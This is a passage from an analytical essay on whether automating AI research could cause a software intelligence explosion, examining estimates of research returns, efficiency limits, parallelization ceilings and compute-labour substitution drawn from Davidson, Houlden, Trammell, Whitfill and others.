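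This calculation so far omits φ, the conversion from software efficiency to research labour in the earlier formula. Greenblatt first guessed a φ of about 1.1, which keeps the product close to one. After reading Davidson's estimate, he thought a value near 2 more likely, which raises the product to about 1.8. The even odds are a judgement he adds to this arithmetic. They are not fully independent support for Davidson's forecast, because both now rely on the assumption that affects the result most.

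The weights matter almost as much. Ho and Whitfill gave labour a weight of only a third. With that weight, Greenblatt's growth rates give a figure below 0.4, or below 0.8 with φ = 2. So his forecast depends on labour being able to do much of the research without more compute.

### Four decades of chip research

None of these calculations shows that an estimated exponent stays the same as research effort grows many times over. The best evidence on that comes from semiconductors. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They added up research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divided the total by the pay of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers.

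The number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or by 6.8 per cent a year. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year throughout (both rates are in natural logarithms). Dividing the growth rate of density by that of researchers gives an r of about 5, which corresponds to a β of 0.2. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) again report, in the published version of the paper, that doubling density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

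The result depends on whose research counts, as the alternatives in the working paper show:

| Research counted | Rise in effort | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Chip industry, narrowest count | 8-fold | 7.3 |
| Chip industry, main estimate | 18-fold | 5.1 |
| Chip industry, broadest count | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 2.6 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 0.29 |

Intel did just 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971 and could draw on the rest, so the 347-fold rise in its research effort is not as wide a test as it looks. Across the whole industry, effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on how it is counted, while density kept growing at a nearly steady pace. Research effort across the economy rose by a similar factor, but economic growth slowed by almost half.

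Researchers sustained the pace while density rose about three-million-fold in those 43 years. For a forecast of AI software, this gives some support to the assumption that β can hold over a long rise in A. The support for extrapolating over a long rise in effort is much weaker, because even a 26-fold increase is fewer than five doublings, while a thousandfold increase is about ten. Bloom and colleagues also assumed that density grew at a constant rate, so their estimate is an average for the whole period and cannot show whether r was higher in the 1970s than in the 2000s.

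An r of 5 for chips does not suggest that software is above the threshold, because the threshold of one applies when A measures the capacity to do research, and transistors per chip do not measure that. Eth and Davidson cite similar values of r for the price of computing, about 7 over the long run and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. They warn that both may be too high, since factories also became cheaper through practice and scale.

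Semiconductors are also an unusually favourable case, with the lowest positive β in the study. For corn, soybeans and wheat, r lies between 0.14 and 0.27. For the American economy, the working paper's β of 3.4 gives an r of 0.29, while Epoch AI takes a value of about 0.32 from the 2020 version and gets 0.25 when it repeats the estimate. At any of these values of r, a feedback loop between AI and its own research would die down, even with φ = 2.

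Researchers can estimate r for AI software directly instead of inferring it from other fields such as corn, so the low figure for the economy matters less than it might seem. That figure does show that chips are a poor guide to technology in general. Exponents can also change within a field. Bloom and colleagues found that research into two kinds of cancer became more productive from 1975 to the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards.

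An obvious objection is that the chip industry expanded over decades. At 6.8 per cent a year, research effort takes ten years to double and about a century to rise a thousandfold. Bloom and colleagues set λ to one, but warn that its short-run value may differ from its long-run value. Doubling research in a single year could cause worse talent shortages and more duplicated work than expanding gradually. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* raises the related concern that economists have validated growth models of this kind against growth of a few per cent a year.

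Defenders of the extrapolation can reply that a lower λ in a rush does not lower r if β falls in proportion. But β describes how hard the remaining ideas are to find, and hurrying does not make them easier to find. If only λ falls, say from 1 to 0.5, r halves and Davidson's median drops from 1.2 to 0.6. Defenders have a stronger case against the claim that chips provide no evidence, because after the initial jump, effort in the loop grows only as fast as software improves, and the rush may ease if that growth is moderate.

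### Researchers who become cleverer

Returns could be higher outside the historical range than inside it. The historical data describe a workforce that grew mainly by adding people. Nobody could make the average researcher think twice as fast or hold ten times as much in mind, and if Greenblatt is right about falling quality, the average researcher became less able as companies hired more. AI researchers could increase in both number and ability. One researcher who works twice as fast also avoids much of the duplication that occurs when two people work in parallel.

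Eth and Davidson expect AI systems to coordinate better than people too, because copies could share databases and memories in a way that people cannot. Better coordination would raise λ in the Jones law. Greenblatt uses a λ of 0.7 to discount parallel work. If that value is right for people, and AI systems reached a λ of 1 with the same β, r would rise from 0.96 to about 1.4. But copies of one model might tend to have the same ideas, which would make λ lower for AI than for people. Both the size and the direction of the change in λ are therefore guesses.

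In an online discussion of such forecasts, one participant went further and argued that the returns to human research are almost no evidence about a runaway improvement in software. On this view, progress would take off when AI systems began to scale up a mental resource that people could never expand, perhaps the ability to reach a good design from very few experiments, or to quickly develop theory that would take people a thousand years. Data from before that point would be as uninformative about the takeoff as data from before 2020 are about how fast COVID-19 spreads.

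Another participant replied that the first AI researchers may resemble a large human workforce, especially while people still manage them. Returns to human research should then be a fair guide to the early stage, which matters because later improvements must build on it. If returns are too low for progress to compound at the start, a runaway becomes less likely overall. The critic still objected that a failure to take off at one level of ability rules out takeoff only at that level, and the next level might be enough.

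The reply seems right about the early stage, and it makes the extrapolation reasonable within that limited scope. But using the argument from cleverer researchers to raise r also makes the forecast harder to support. The more AI researchers differ from people, the less the 1.4 from computer vision applies to them and the more the forecast depends on φ, for which Davidson has only small experiments and studies of human workers.

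## The view that returns fall as efficiency limits approach

There is a limit to how efficient AI software can become on a fixed set of chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) gives the example that nobody could train an AI system to human level with the compute that GPT-4 uses for a single step of its output.

A Jones law with constant exponents has no efficiency limit. Even with r below one, AI systems doing all the research would eventually raise A past every finite level. So r cannot stay constant all the way to the efficiency limit, where it must be zero because doubling research effort would produce no further doublings of software. If λ stays the same, β must rise without bound as A approaches the limit.

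A forecast depends on how far r falls over the next few orders of magnitude, and the existence of a limit does not determine that.

### A straight line to zero

Davidson and Houlden, who wrote the paper for the research organisation Forethought, simulate what happens after AI systems take over AI research. They assume that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace every human researcher. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold, while compute stays fixed. From then on they follow software one doubling at a time. Each doubling takes

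2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here p measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to extra labour alone. It equals λ × α, where α is the weight of labour in research effort. Their central values are λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, so p is 0.3, and doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 1.23. They also multiply r by α, because labour is the only input that grows in their scenario. Their central r is the 1.2 at the end of Davidson's chain of adjustments to the vision estimate.

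Suppose that software can double N times before it reaches the limit, and that r starts at r₀. After every doubling, Davidson and Houlden subtract r₀/N from r. After n doublings,

r = r₀ × (1 − n/N)

The returns to research, r, fall linearly with the log of software efficiency and reach zero at the efficiency limit. Acceleration ends when r falls to one. If r starts at r₀, this happens after efficiency has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to the limit, measured on the log scale.

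If r starts at 1.4 and the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, that fraction is 0.29, so progress stops accelerating after 2.9 orders of magnitude. The table compares this case with one in which r stays at 1.4 all the way to the limit. Both cases use p = 0.3 and start with a doubling every 11 days, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate for the period just after AI takes over the research.

| Orders of magnitude gained | r on the straight line | Growth rate (start = 1) | Months taken | Growth rate if r stays at 1.4 | Months taken |
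|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 16 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.006 | 78 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

If r falls in a straight line, growth peaks only 37 per cent above its starting pace, returns to that pace after a gain of about five orders of magnitude, and then drops steeply. But progress remains fast for some time after it stops accelerating. A hundred-thousandfold gain takes about five months if r falls this way and four if r stays constant, a small difference given the other uncertainties. The two forecasts diverge widely only after that.

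Davidson and Houlden's median estimates are an r of 1.2 and 11 orders of magnitude of room for improvement before efficiency limits are reached. With these values, acceleration ends after 1.8 orders of magnitude of improvement, and growth peaks about 12 per cent above its starting pace. Nearly all of the speed in this central case comes from the initial jump in labour rather than from the feedback loop.

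Their one empirical reason to expect a steady decline is that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, so software may come to resemble the average field. They had already applied the same rule to the years before full automation. They started with an r of 1.7 and ten orders of magnitude of room for improvement, then subtracted 0.17 for each of the three orders they expected by 2030. This is the deduction of 0.5 in the last step of Davidson's chain. They assume a straight-line decline mostly for convenience, and warn that it could easily be wrong in either direction.

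### From ranges to probabilities

The forecast depends mainly on the size of the initial speed-up, the starting value of r and the distance to the limit. The response to extra labour, p, matters less. Davidson and Houlden chose a range for each:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Starting r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
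| Orders of magnitude to the limit | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Response to extra labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Most of Davidson and Houlden's evidence suggests an initial speed-up of more than eightfold. Five AI researchers guessed how much such a workforce would accelerate AI progress overall, and their average answer implies a tenfold speed-up in software. When the same researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, their estimates implied a 28-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives 15-fold, because 30 times as many researchers multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Faster thinking has the larger exponent because it causes no duplicated work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

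They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws one value at random from each range and runs the model. The share of runs with a given outcome is the estimated probability of that outcome. The draws are evenly spread on a log scale, except for the distance to the limit, which is evenly spread in orders of magnitude.

Davidson and Houlden report their results in years of AI progress at the recent rate, counting both better software and more compute. They assume each has contributed half, so with compute fixed, software must advance by six years' worth to match three years of overall progress. In 57 per cent of runs, at least three years of overall progress happen within one year, and in 18 per cent at least ten years do. The figures for the same amounts of progress within four months are 41 and 12 per cent. Davidson and Houlden round the one-year results to about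 60 and 20 per cent and ask readers not to trust the exact numbers.

The initial speed-up alone could produce the 60 per cent figure, without any further acceleration. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* on the online forum LessWrong, Lukas Finnveden worked through the model and noted that if r stayed at one, three years of progress would fit into one whenever the initial speed-up exceeded sixfold. Davidson and Houlden's distribution gives a 60 per cent chance of a speed-up that large. Values of r above and below one change the outcome of many individual runs, but their effects on the total roughly cancel out. The efficiency limit hardly matters over only three years of progress, and Finnveden found that the decline in r lowers the three-year probability by only 5 to 10 per cent.

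Ten years of progress is much harder to reach. Effective training compute, which combines better software with more computing, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so ten years of progress at that rate is ten orders of magnitude. In two-fifths of the runs, the limit is less than ten orders of magnitude away.

### How much room is left

Davidson and Houlden start with the human brain to estimate the distance to the limit. They assume that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second and learns for about 10^9 seconds (30 years), so a lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations. They suppose that training the first AI system able to do all AI research takes 10^28 operations. The gap gives a central estimate of four orders of magnitude, which they widen to between two and six. The calculation leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain.

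They then estimate how far software could go beyond the brain by multiplying together a list of possible gains. Better teaching material might bring a 3- to 300-fold gain, since most of what people see and hear teaches them little about research and AI systems could prepare far better lessons. Escaping the brain's physical constraints might bring a 3- to 100-fold gain. For example, signals in the brain travel slowly, and a synapse can adjust only to activity nearby, whereas training can update an entire artificial network at once. A better learning algorithm might add a 3- to 30-fold gain, because evolution searches blindly and the genome can hold only about a billion bits. Combining the best features of different human minds and coordinating better than people do might each add a 3- to 10-fold gain.

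Including further gains from more training data and more relevant data, the low ends of the ranges multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ends to 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that some gains overlapped, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the distance to the brain gives the total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter asked why a better learning algorithm should yield at most a 30-fold gain instead of a 300-fold or 3-million-fold one. Known physical limits barely constrain the answer. The commenter also worried that readers would mistake a formal model with a Monte Carlo simulation for strong evidence about the size of the explosion. Davidson conceded much of this. He had asked various people to guess the gains and others to review their guesses, and he agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than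 the simulation's range. The paper now includes stronger warnings, and he removed a claim that it evaluated "exactly" how dramatic the explosion would be.

He disagreed that the paper contained no evidence about the limit. He replied that ten orders of magnitude is more than many technologies have ever gained, and that readers can check the reasoning behind some items on the list, such as the variation between people. This is a fair defence of having an estimate, but it does not justify the upper end. Finnveden had already found an error there, because the paper originally gave the sum of the high ends as 12 orders of magnitude and he counted 14. Davidson corrected the sum and kept the cap at ten.

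He also tested raising the cap from ten to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the brain. This increased the chance of ten years' progress in one year from about 15 to about 25 per cent, but barely changed the chance of three years' progress. A higher cap also makes r fall more slowly. If r starts at 1.4, acceleration ends after 1.7 orders of magnitude of improvement when there is room for six, after 4.6 when there is room for 16, and after 8.6 when there is room for 30.

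History does little to narrow the range. Davidson and Houlden cite a hundredfold rise in training efficiency at GPT-2's level over three years and note that Epoch AI found no gain much larger than that, which could suggest that 16 orders of magnitude is far too many. But Finnveden pointed out that this record measures reductions in the compute needed for a fixed capability, while Davidson and Houlden's limit concerns how much capability a fixed amount of compute can produce. They expect much less room for reducing compute at a fixed capability, because compute cannot fall below a few basic operations. Davidson accepted that the historical comparison was therefore weaker than he had thought. The same mismatch affects r, since the vision estimate behind it also tracks falling compute at fixed performance.

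Finnveden's example of a large gain was the cost of transistors, which fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that early transistors were much worse than anything evolution had produced, so they had an unusual amount of room to improve. He roughly calculated that ordinary computing could become about six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than the brain before reaching a physical limit. That figure is for hardware, so it is at best an analogy for software.

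### A gradual or a late decline

A straight line is one of many paths r could take to zero. Davidson and Houlden mention that r might instead stay near its current value until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit. It might also fall much earlier, perhaps because further improvements require enormous experiments that fixed hardware cannot run. Software could also reach a different limit first, such as the best possible code for a given chip or the minimum time per research cycle that the philosopher Toby Ord has considered.

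In Finnveden's runs, changing only the shape of the decline nearly doubles the chance of ten years' progress in one year. The chance is 18 per cent if r falls in a straight line as software approaches the limit, and 33 per cent if r stays constant until software reaches the same limit. With no limit, it is about 60 per cent.

Davidson suspects that the straight line is too favourable to an explosion. If r started at 4 and the limit were 15 orders of magnitude away, the straight line would keep r above one for more than 11 of those orders, but he thinks there is a good chance that r would fall below one after only a few. One possible reason is that much recent progress came from a huge existing stock of internet text. He doubts that AI systems will find anything as easy to exploit, although they might create better-targeted training data themselves.

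Chips are the best counterexample to an early decline in returns, because steady growth in research effort kept density doubling every two years through a three-million-fold rise. If r had fallen in a straight line and that rise had used up half the room for improvement, density would have been doubling only every four years by 2014, a slowdown that observers of Moore's law could hardly have missed. But the steady pace does not reveal how much room remained, since returns can stay constant for a long time either because the limit is far away or because the decline comes late.

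If returns to AI software research have been falling gradually, past progress should show signs of it, though probably faint ones. In the example above, r falls by 0.14 per order of magnitude. Extending that trend back over seven years of threefold annual gains, or 3.3 orders of magnitude, gives an earlier r of about 1.9. If effort grew at a steady rate throughout, software progress would have slowed by a quarter, for instance from fourfold a year to 2.8-fold. Estimates of software progress are far too imprecise to reveal such a change. Recent estimates of yearly gains are higher than earlier ones, but they are based on different tests, and effort may also have grown faster.

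A measured decline in r would be valuable because analysts could extend it to estimate the remaining room. If r fell from 1.8 to 1.4 over three orders of magnitude, a straight line would reach zero after another 10.5. But this estimate is very sensitive to error in r. It would be 21 orders of magnitude if the earlier r was really 1.6, and only seven if it was 2.0. The 90 per cent interval for r in computer vision is much wider than these differences. A fall in r could also come from a growing number of researchers duplicating more of each other's work, in which case it would not show how close the limit is.

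If returns fell only near the limit, past data would show a constant r whether the limit was two orders of magnitude away or 20. With software improving threefold a year, the last order of magnitude would take at least two years, so researchers would have some time to notice that returns were falling. With an AI workforce, they might have much less time. In the constant-r case in the first table, software goes from eight to nine orders of magnitude above its starting point in about a week.

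## The view that a surge in labour breaks the formula

An efficiency limit restricts how good software can eventually become. Returns to a surge of AI labour could fall well before software reaches that limit, because a field may be unable to use a thousand times as much research labour at once.

Economists designed the Jones law for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill base their own estimates on it, but they would not be surprised if it turned out to be badly wrong for inputs that grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

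Ho and Whitfill mainly object that the law sets no hard limit on parallel work. Every doubling of effort multiplies the pace by the same factor, 2^λ, so under the law any pace is possible with enough researchers. They imagine infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT models. The copies could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and some ideas can only be found after others.

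*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) stretches the law a long way in a calculation for the whole economy. It keeps λ at 0.75 while the effective number of researchers grows fivefold a year for a decade, a rise of about ten-million-fold. With a β of 2.4, technology improves about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. The paper also includes a caveat from the economist Phil Trammell that a fast-growing workforce would probably divide up the most divisible tasks first, so λ would fall as the workforce grew. If λ started at 0.75 and fell by 0.2 with every tenfold rise in effort, a thousandfold surge would speed up progress 22-fold instead of 178-fold.

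### Trammell's ceiling on useful effort

Trammell, who is now head of economics at Epoch AI, has since turned the caveat into a different model. His example is a project to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. The factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join the project, because they must find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once, but somebody has to build it first.

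Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or "parallelization technology", meaning everything that helps people or AI systems divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is one example. In a version that Ho and Whitfill describe, existing software quality, A, replaces parallelization technology and limits how much new effort can achieve at any moment.

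A simplified formula shows how the ceiling works. Let P be the largest research effort that present tools can use. Then

growth rate of A = θ × min(E, P)^λ × A^(−β)

where min(E, P) is the smaller of the two. Suppose that P is 30 times the present effort and λ is 0.5. A thousandfold surge then speeds up progress by a factor of 5.5, the square root of 30, whereas the Jones law gives 32. Another thousandfold surge on top would achieve nothing until P rose.

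Later progress depends on how quickly better software raises the ceiling. If P grows as A to the power m, the growth rate of A varies as A^(mλ − β) for as long as the ceiling limits progress. Growth speeds up only if m × r is above one. With r = 1.4, if m is at least 1, the ceiling rises at least as fast as the AI workforce on fixed chips, and the simple feedback loop still operates. If m is between 0.71 and 1, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. At 0.71, it continues at a steady rate that is faster than before the surge. Below 0.71, the ceiling rises too slowly even for steady growth, and progress slows down. The first three outcomes correspond to the three cases that Trammell distinguishes.

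An r below one still rules out self-sustaining acceleration in this model, so estimates of r are still partly useful. But an r above one is no longer enough for such acceleration, and nobody has measured m. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, research effort has mostly stayed below the ceiling, and the historical record contains little information about how high the ceiling is.

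Trammell gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. First, training runs and experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier steps. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one. Second, researchers must learn from one another's results, fit those results together and avoid repeating one another's work. Like Eth and Davidson, Trammell expects AI systems to coordinate better than people, which could cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. But copies of a present-day model share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

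Davidson is sceptical of a hard ceiling. He argues that if other sciences had one, expanding them would become useless past some point, and no science has ever reached that point. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because sciences have expanded at roughly the rate at which universities and companies could train and hire people, which leaves time for better instruments and organisation to raise the ceiling. A surge would not leave that time. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and he presents the ceiling mainly as a reason to distrust forecasts of its timing.

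### A fixed stock of compute

Even a perfectly coordinated workforce needs computing power to test its ideas. In Davidson's scenario, AI labour grows enormously while experimental compute stays the same, so the result depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists often describe this with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution between inputs is constant. For compute K and labour L, it reads

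E = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Both inputs start at 1, and α is the weight of compute. The substitution parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so E cannot exceed α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, that ceiling is 2^5, or 32.

Davidson works through these ceilings in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He treats E as the pace of software progress, which amounts to setting λ to one. The table also gives the speed-up from smaller surges. Its last column shows the percentage rise in effort if labour grows by another 1 per cent after a thousandfold surge.

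| ρ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 100,000 | Unlimited labour | Effect of 1% more labour after × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling | 0.50% |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 | 0.33% |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 | 0.20% |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.06% |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.001% |

Epoch AI had taken ρ to be about −0.4, from a 2014 estimate by Oberfield and Raval for American manufacturing. At that value, unlimited labour makes progress at most about six times as fast, and a thousandfold surge achieves most of that speedup. Davidson thinks that ρ for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0. He concludes that the exact value within this range matters little while labour is up to a thousand times the human contribution, but matters a great deal once it is a hundred thousand times as large. The table supports his claim about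 the larger surge better than his claim about the smaller one, since a thousandfold surge already makes progress 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0.

The last column matters more for the feedback loop. After a thousandfold surge at ρ = −0.2, doubling the number of AI researchers adds much less than it did before the surge. If compute is fixed and better software only adds labour, growth speeds up only if 0.20 × r is greater than one, so r would have to be above about 5. Davidson's value for r before any deduction for compute was 4, which would give only 0.8, so progress could be slowing down even while it was ten times as fast as before the surge.

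The ceilings also depend on the weights. With the compute weight of two thirds that Ho and Whitfill took from OpenAI's spending, the ceiling of 32 falls to 7.6 and the one of 5.7 falls to 2.8. Duplicated work also lowers the ceilings. With equal weights and the λ of 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden use, the ceiling of 32 falls to 8.

### The Cobb-Douglas case

As ρ approaches zero, the formula turns into a simple product, named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas:

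E = K^α × L^(1 − α)

Labour can always make up for scarce compute in this case, so there is no ceiling. But with a compute weight of two thirds, doubling labour alone raises effort by only 26 per cent. If L = cA in the Jones law and K is fixed, the growth rate of A varies as A to the power λ × (1 − α) − β. Growth therefore accelerates only if (1 − α) × r, here a third of r, exceeds one. Ho and Whitfill's 0.96 becomes 0.32, and the median of 1.44 for computer vision becomes 0.48. They report that this correction puts all their central estimates below one.

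A thousandfold surge in labour could still speed up progress tenfold if λ is one, and 3.2-fold if λ is 0.5. But the acceleration would sustain itself only if r were above 3, or above 1.5 with Davidson's φ of 2.

The weight of two thirds is inferred from spending. A company's budget shares measure how much each input contributes only if the company can buy as much of both as it wants at the going price. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. If they would hire more at the same pay but cannot find them, the wage bill understates what labour contributes and the correction is too large. However, *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, a US Census Bureau working paper, suggests that research in general depends heavily on equipment. It finds that growth in inputs other than labour accounts for at least 77 per cent of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s. That figure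 can't be used as a weight for compute, because it reflects how fast those inputs grew as well as how much each unit of them matters.

### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (ρ = 1 − 1/σ), directly from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If σ is above one, labour can substitute for compute and the threshold is r = 1, as in the simplest loop. If σ is exactly one, the Cobb-Douglas condition applies. If σ is below one, acceleration on fixed compute requires a negative β, meaning that new ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a human staff of constant size could then produce an intelligence explosion without any AI researchers.

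Their method assumes that each company buys the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wants to do. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company should use more compute per employee, and σ measures how much more. If the relative price of compute halves and σ is 2.58, compute per employee rises sixfold, so spending on compute triples relative to spending on wages.

Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, and pay from company accounts where possible and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They priced compute at the rental rates for the chips each company was probably running. Their regression compares compute per employee with the relative price of compute and labour, after allowing for lasting differences between the companies. It gives a σ of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6, which would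 mean that labour can easily replace compute.

They then ran a version that replaces compute as the scarce input with experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The number of such experiments is research compute divided by the compute used to train leading models. Adding training compute to the regression to estimate this version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing. A 95 per cent interval based on the larger of their two standard errors reaches about 0.7, the manufacturing value.

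Both answers come from the fact that wages fell as a share of research spending. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies responded by spending a larger share of their money on compute, as buyers do when one input can easily replace another. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. If the input is experiments rather than units of compute, companies spent a larger share on something whose price was rising, as buyers do when they cannot manage without it.

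Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute should have left the estimate unchanged. The change would count against the 2.58, but the comparison has a flaw. Their only figure for the split between research and training compute came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and training compute enters both sides of the second regression. That regression accounts for 98 per cent of the variation, but much of that fit comes from this overlap.

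The compute figures may be far off. A reader calculated that, by this method, OpenAI's research compute would have cost about $30 million, whereas its 2024 budget allotted $1 billion for it. An error by the same factor every year would not affect σ, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the factor was constant.

In an online discussion, the two economists also recalculated the raw-compute version to allow for better software, which lets a unit of compute do more research each year. The effective price of compute then falls faster than the rental price, so the same change in companies' behaviour suggests a weaker response to price. If software efficiency doubles every eight months, σ is 0.89 instead of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.10. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, with Cobb-Douglas well within the margin of error. The correction is sensible, and it greatly weakens the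 evidence that most favoured easy substitution.

### Cheaper experiments

The same observation leads to the best reply to the compute objection. Davidson argues that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs double, so effort doubles whatever the value of ρ. In the notation above, E becomes A × F(K, L), where F is the constant-elasticity formula and K and L are the chips used for experiments and for AI researchers. With K and L fixed, F is constant, so the growth rate of A again varies as A^(λ − β) and the threshold returns to r = 1.

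This reply holds for a thousandfold surge in labour, but only for the period after the initial speed-up. When labour first jumps, software has not yet improved, and each experiment needs as much compute as before. The ceilings in the table therefore apply in full to the initial speed-up, which would be tenfold at ρ = −0.2 and about fivefold at −0.4. After that, every gain in efficiency raises the ceiling. A forecaster who accepts the reply should expect a smaller initial speed-up than the Jones law gives, followed by acceleration or decline depending on r.

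The reply depends on the compute needed for experiments falling as fast as the compute needed to run AI researchers. That is uncertain, because experiments consist mostly of training, unlike the work of AI researchers. If ρ is negative, the slower-growing input eventually determines the rate of progress. Returns would then have to exceed one for experiments as well as for AI labour.

Sceptics can also answer that only near-frontier experiments count. As models become more capable, the experiments needed to improve them grow too, which cancels out the gain in efficiency. Davidson responds that companies may be able to learn from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of their compute. He adds that software progress has not slowed over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen because training runs grew faster than the total supply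 of AI compute.

The historical response is less decisive than it looks, because a leading company may have kept up its own number of large experiments while the world's total fell. It is also uncertain how much a company could learn from small experiments. A company that tested only small models could have underrated the transformer, whose gains are much larger at high training compute. A company could instead stop making its models more capable for a while and use each efficiency gain to reduce the compute that each experiment needs. It could then run more experiments, but it would learn less from them about the stronger models it eventually wanted to build.

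### Research redesigned around scarce compute

Estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero when economists look at longer periods. Davidson cites an explanation by Charles Jones, who proposed this growth law. A sudden influx of workers does little for a factory with a fixed set of machines, but over time people invent methods that suit the new balance of workers and machines. This may take decades in human industries. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks.

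Davidson suggests that abundant AI workers could design each experiment more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, optimise every piece of code, and generate much better ideas before testing any. They could also improve the tools and instructions around existing models, which takes little training compute. He stresses that only one route to better AI has to work, so the route that makes the best use of abundant labour will determine the effective ρ. He notes that unlimited AI labour could replace compute altogether by working through a neural network's arithmetic in thought, but concedes that this is infeasible. It also wouldn't remove the need for compute, since the AI systems doing the arithmetic would themselves need chips.

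Redesign would probably help after a thousandfold surge, but only to a limited extent. If it succeeds completely in Jones's sense, ρ rises to zero. This is the Cobb-Douglas case, where a compute weight of two thirds still cuts r to a third. To do better, the new methods would also have to reduce the weight of compute. Some of the savings on Davidson's list are also one-time gains, since a company that has cancelled all its wasteful experiments cannot save more that way. AI systems would also need to use the same scarce chips to test which new ways of organising research are effective.

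### Evidence from other industries

Davidson gives several reasons not to apply manufacturing estimates to AI research. The estimates vary from about −1.2 to −0.15, and they come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two. They also leave out any gain from cleverer or faster-thinking workers. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. AI researchers can also test ideas on tiny models, and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent.

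The narrow range of the data is a good reason to doubt the ceilings of 6 and 32, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that there is no ceiling, because nobody has tested the Cobb-Douglas formula over a thousandfold change in labour either. Low figures also come from outside manufacturing. An estimate for research and development itself, for 1968 to 2019, puts σ at 0.7 to 0.8, which corresponds to a ρ between −0.43 and −0.25. With equal weights, unlimited labour would then speed up progress 5- to 16-fold.

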